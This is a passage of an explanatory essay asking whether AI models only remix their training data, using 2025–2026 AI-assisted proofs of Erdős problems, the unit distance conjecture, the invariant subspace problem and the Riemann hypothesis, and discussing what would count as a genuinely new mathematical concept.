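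Reinforcement learning also uses a model's own attempts, and Wu and colleagues think this is one reason it succeeds at teaching self-correction. But a model rewarded for right answers can improve without getting better at correcting wrong ones. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had mostly learned to make fewer mistakes in their first answers. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one and 7.7 in the other, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

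## If a model proves something new, is it still repeating?

Models often miss their own errors, but in mathematics other people can check a proof, as can a program if the proof is in a formal language. Mathematicians can also search the literature for earlier solutions. Open problems are therefore the hardest test of the claim that a model only repeats its training data. In 2026 models proved a series of results that nobody had proved before. The best understood of these proofs uses well-known tools where nobody had used them before. It is less clear whether any model has invented a new concept.

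### False starts on the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists which of them are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones, but it had found them in published papers. Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post. In an earlier case, GPT-5 had discovered that somebody solved problem 339 about twenty years before. Sébastien Bubeck, also at OpenAI, had described that case more accurately, as a feat of literature search.

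Models were soon writing proofs themselves, but several of these turned out to match results in older papers. However, nobody found an earlier solution to Problem 728, which GPT-5.2 solved in January 2026 together with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs a computer can check. The problem builds on a rule about factorials: whenever a + b = n, a! × b! divides n! exactly. For example, 10! divided by 4! × 6! is 210. The problem is to find, roughly, how far a + b can exceed n if a similar rule is still to hold.

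Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who has followed this work closely, called the solution more or less autonomous, after some human feedback on a first attempt. He added that the website's users had to reconstruct what Erdős meant, and that a search had found similar results with similar proofs. So the new result came from a method that was not very new.

Another case from the same month shows how hard it is to be sure that a result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281, and at first nobody knew of an earlier solution. Then a user of Bloom's site noticed that the answer follows from a 1936 theorem and another in a 1966 book. Erdős co-authored the 1936 theorem and apparently never made the connection. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof took a different route, so it probably wasn't a copy. But a search for the problem would have found nothing, because the two theorems were in different places.

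Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions an AI system produced alone, solutions it produced with people, and cases where AI only searched the literature or translated a known proof into formal code. It also lists whether a later literature search found the full result, part of it or nothing. Tao warns that some of these problems are very hard, while others are open mainly because few people have tried them. Some are worded in a way that allows a trivial solution. People publicise successes more than failures, so the record can't show how often models succeed.

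For an obscure problem, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a proof is new. Older papers may use different terms, and outsiders can't search the companies' training data. Specialists have been watching for solutions to famous problems for decades, so they are much less likely to have overlooked one.

### Points one unit apart

One of Erdős's most famous problems, from 1946, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems.

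Placing n points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at that distance. A square grid gives nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair uses two points. Erdős saw that shrinking the grid gives more pairs. If the lines are 1/5 of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are 5 steps apart along a line, or 3 steps apart in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 others at the right distance.

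| Arrangement of a million points | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Row | 999,999 |
| Square grid, spacing 1 | 1,998,000 |
| Square grid, spacing 1/5 | 5,962,048 |

The number 12 comes from factorisation:

1. Write the grid point a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i² = −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and they factor into primes much as ordinary whole numbers do.
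2. Among them, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i).
3. There are three ways to multiply two of these factors: (2 + i)² = 3 + 4i, (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5, and (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i. All three results lie 5 steps from the origin.
4. Quarter turns of the grid take each of these points to three more, which makes 12.

A distance with more factors of this kind gives each point more neighbours, but it is also longer, so it needs a larger grid. With the best choice of distance, Erdős's grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra exponent C/log log n shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent must shrink to zero in every arrangement, and most specialists believed it.

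The model proved that it doesn't have to. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small at first, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. But the exponent stays fixed as n grows, so the new arrangements eventually beat the grids by any factor. The best upper limit, from 1984, is still a constant multiple of n^(4/3), so nobody knows the true rate.

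The construction keeps Erdős's idea but replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries can produce many more differences of length one. The hard part is showing that suitable systems exist. The model did this with infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems, each built on the one before, and with Golod–Shafarevich theory, which dates from the 1960s and proves that such towers exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they had anything to do with distances in a plane.

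Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, called the use of number theory elegant and clever. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry and answered with "a moderated yes", because number theory has more to contribute there than they had suspected. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, later observed that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. But nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should.

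This is strong evidence against the more literal readings of repetition. There was no proof to recite, and the prevailing opinion in the literature was that the conjecture was true. Still, the link between unit distances and the Gaussian integers had been in print since 1946. One could say that the model followed a solution template, taking a familiar plan (use numbers that factor in many ways) and replacing one part, but specialists had the same template for 80 years and didn't make that replacement.

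### Two other counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped produce a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating the stretching factor and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao commented that this one is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Something must therefore have narrowed the search, but the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether that was earlier work on the conjecture or a new idea.

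In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. A subspace is invariant under an operator if the operator maps it into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. The model constructed an operator that has none.

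A careless reader could mistake an old result for a new one here. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. A model that reproduced one of those would have proved nothing new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore checked that the formal statement is about a Hilbert space, and it is. The proof also passed three separate proof checkers. A 2023 preprint by Enflo argued that every operator on a Hilbert space does have such a subspace, so the literature on Hilbert spaces would have been a poor guide to the answer. Specialists have had only days to study the construction, so it is too early to tell how much it draws on the older ones.

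### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version of it. (Aaronson later explained that the title is ironic.) If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the gap between this kind of estimate and the actual number of primes below n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

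On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes one such check, in which all 175,187 files compiled and two independently written checkers accepted the proof.

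A computer check proves that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from. The first experts to read the proof emphasised how much existing mathematics it uses. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appears to draw on the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

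*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into three stages:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, which holds across arbitrarily distant stretches of numbers.
2. If the hypothesis were false on one side of a certain line, those sums would have to break the bound somewhere.
3. A known symmetry rules out exceptions on the other side too.

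The second and third stages are well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which combines several established parts of number theory. This combination could contain a new idea, but nobody has yet identified one. Four days after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

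In a March interview, before the proof, Tao said that a solution would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). From early readings, the proof seems to rely on a new connection, though Williams considers it too long and too rough for anyone to say yet.

The Riemann proof is also a less direct test of a model than the unit distance proof, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge wrote that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. Neither remark shows who supplied which idea. In August, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis on request and failed, but had found a different result about the same function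 along the way. Anthropic presented that result as an extension of mathematicians' earlier ideas. But guidance can't explain every success. Torres, summarising a report in *Quanta Magazine*, notes that OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

### What would not count as a remix?

None of these proofs refutes Bender, who holds that a model's output is a remix of its training data and that the parrot phrase is a description, not a hypothesis. A remix can be new, but if any new output could count as a remix, we learn nothing about what models can do by calling their output one. What the word rules out depends on how large the remixed pieces have to be.

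Saying that a model only rearranges pieces it has seen rules out nothing if the pieces are letters. The writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages in an alphabet of 25 symbols. It would contain 25^1,312,000 books, including a proof of every theorem that can be proved in 410 pages. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) borrows a comparison with this library from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a critic that this wording makes Alpöge sound too passive. Almost every book in the library is gibberish, so describing a proof as a new arrangement of old letters leaves out the difficulty of finding it.

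The same is true if the pieces are steps of logic. Every formal proof combines axioms by fixed rules. Rubinstein checked the Riemann proof and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and most human proofs would depend on the same three if someone translated them into Lean. In this sense all mathematics is recombination. Henri Poincaré, a leading mathematician of his time, took a similar view of human invention in 1908. He argued that anyone can make new combinations but most are worthless, so inventing means choosing the few that are useful.

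The parrot description rules out more when it specifies how a model chooses its words. Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper described a haphazard process, guided by which words and phrases tend to occur together. Such a process should rarely produce a long argument without a mistake. It should also rarely bring class field towers into a problem about points in a plane, since few texts can have discussed both.

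A haphazard process is unlikely to find a long proof even if it makes many attempts and a checker discards the bad ones, though a defender of the description could argue that it might eventually succeed. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices, each with ten plausible options, only one of which leads to a proof. Picking at random succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If a checker could identify the right option at every step, 1,000 tries would be enough. But a program like Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, and a valid step may not lead to a proof. The model, or the person guiding it, still has to judge which steps are promising.

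So the narrow version of the claim, in which the model chooses haphazardly, fits these proofs badly. The broad version fits them, but it fits Poincaré's account of mathematicians just as well. Bender can still maintain that the model means nothing by its proof, because proving a theorem isn't evidence for or against that.

### Results, combinations and concepts

Some human discoveries seem to go beyond combining what was already there. In the number system of all a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 factors in two different ways, as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). This breaks many arguments that work for ordinary whole numbers. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer restored unique factorisation in such systems by inventing "ideal numbers". Other mathematicians turned these into a general theory and used it on problems Kummer had never considered. The unit distance proof uses class field towers,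 which are part of that theory, so it depends on a concept that somebody had to invent.

| What is new | Example | Has a model done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A sentence that isn't in the training data | Yes, routinely |
| Result | The solution to Erdős problem 728 | Yes |
| Combination | Class field towers applied to distances in a plane | Yes |
| Concept | Kummer's ideal numbers | Possibly |

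The boundary between the last two is not sharp, because Kummer also had existing mathematics to work with. One practical sign of a new concept is that other people later use it elsewhere.

The best candidate so far comes from OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even an answer close to the best one is too hard to compute efficiently. Proofs in this area use codes, which are ways of writing down information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", rather than using either of the two codes she would have expected.

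This was a first impression on the night the proof came out. Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and suspected that a more natural code might work. A strange construction that works once may be a new concept or just a complicated device for one proof, and nobody will know which until people understand it well enough to use it on something else.

Tao calls part of this work canonicalisation, which means giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes from a 2026 lecture. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they say that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but it is a poor test of repetition, because an argument nobody understands can still be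 new.

Researchers could test invention more directly outside mathematics. They could take a model whose training data ended before a recent method for training language models was published, and ask it to invent one that works as well. They could then compare the gain from the model's method with the known gain from the human one.

A checker would help a model less in such a test than it does with proofs. A proof is either valid or not, while a small gain in a training experiment may be noise, and each experiment takes time and money. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the researchers would be comparing the model with a human method they had chosen because it worked.
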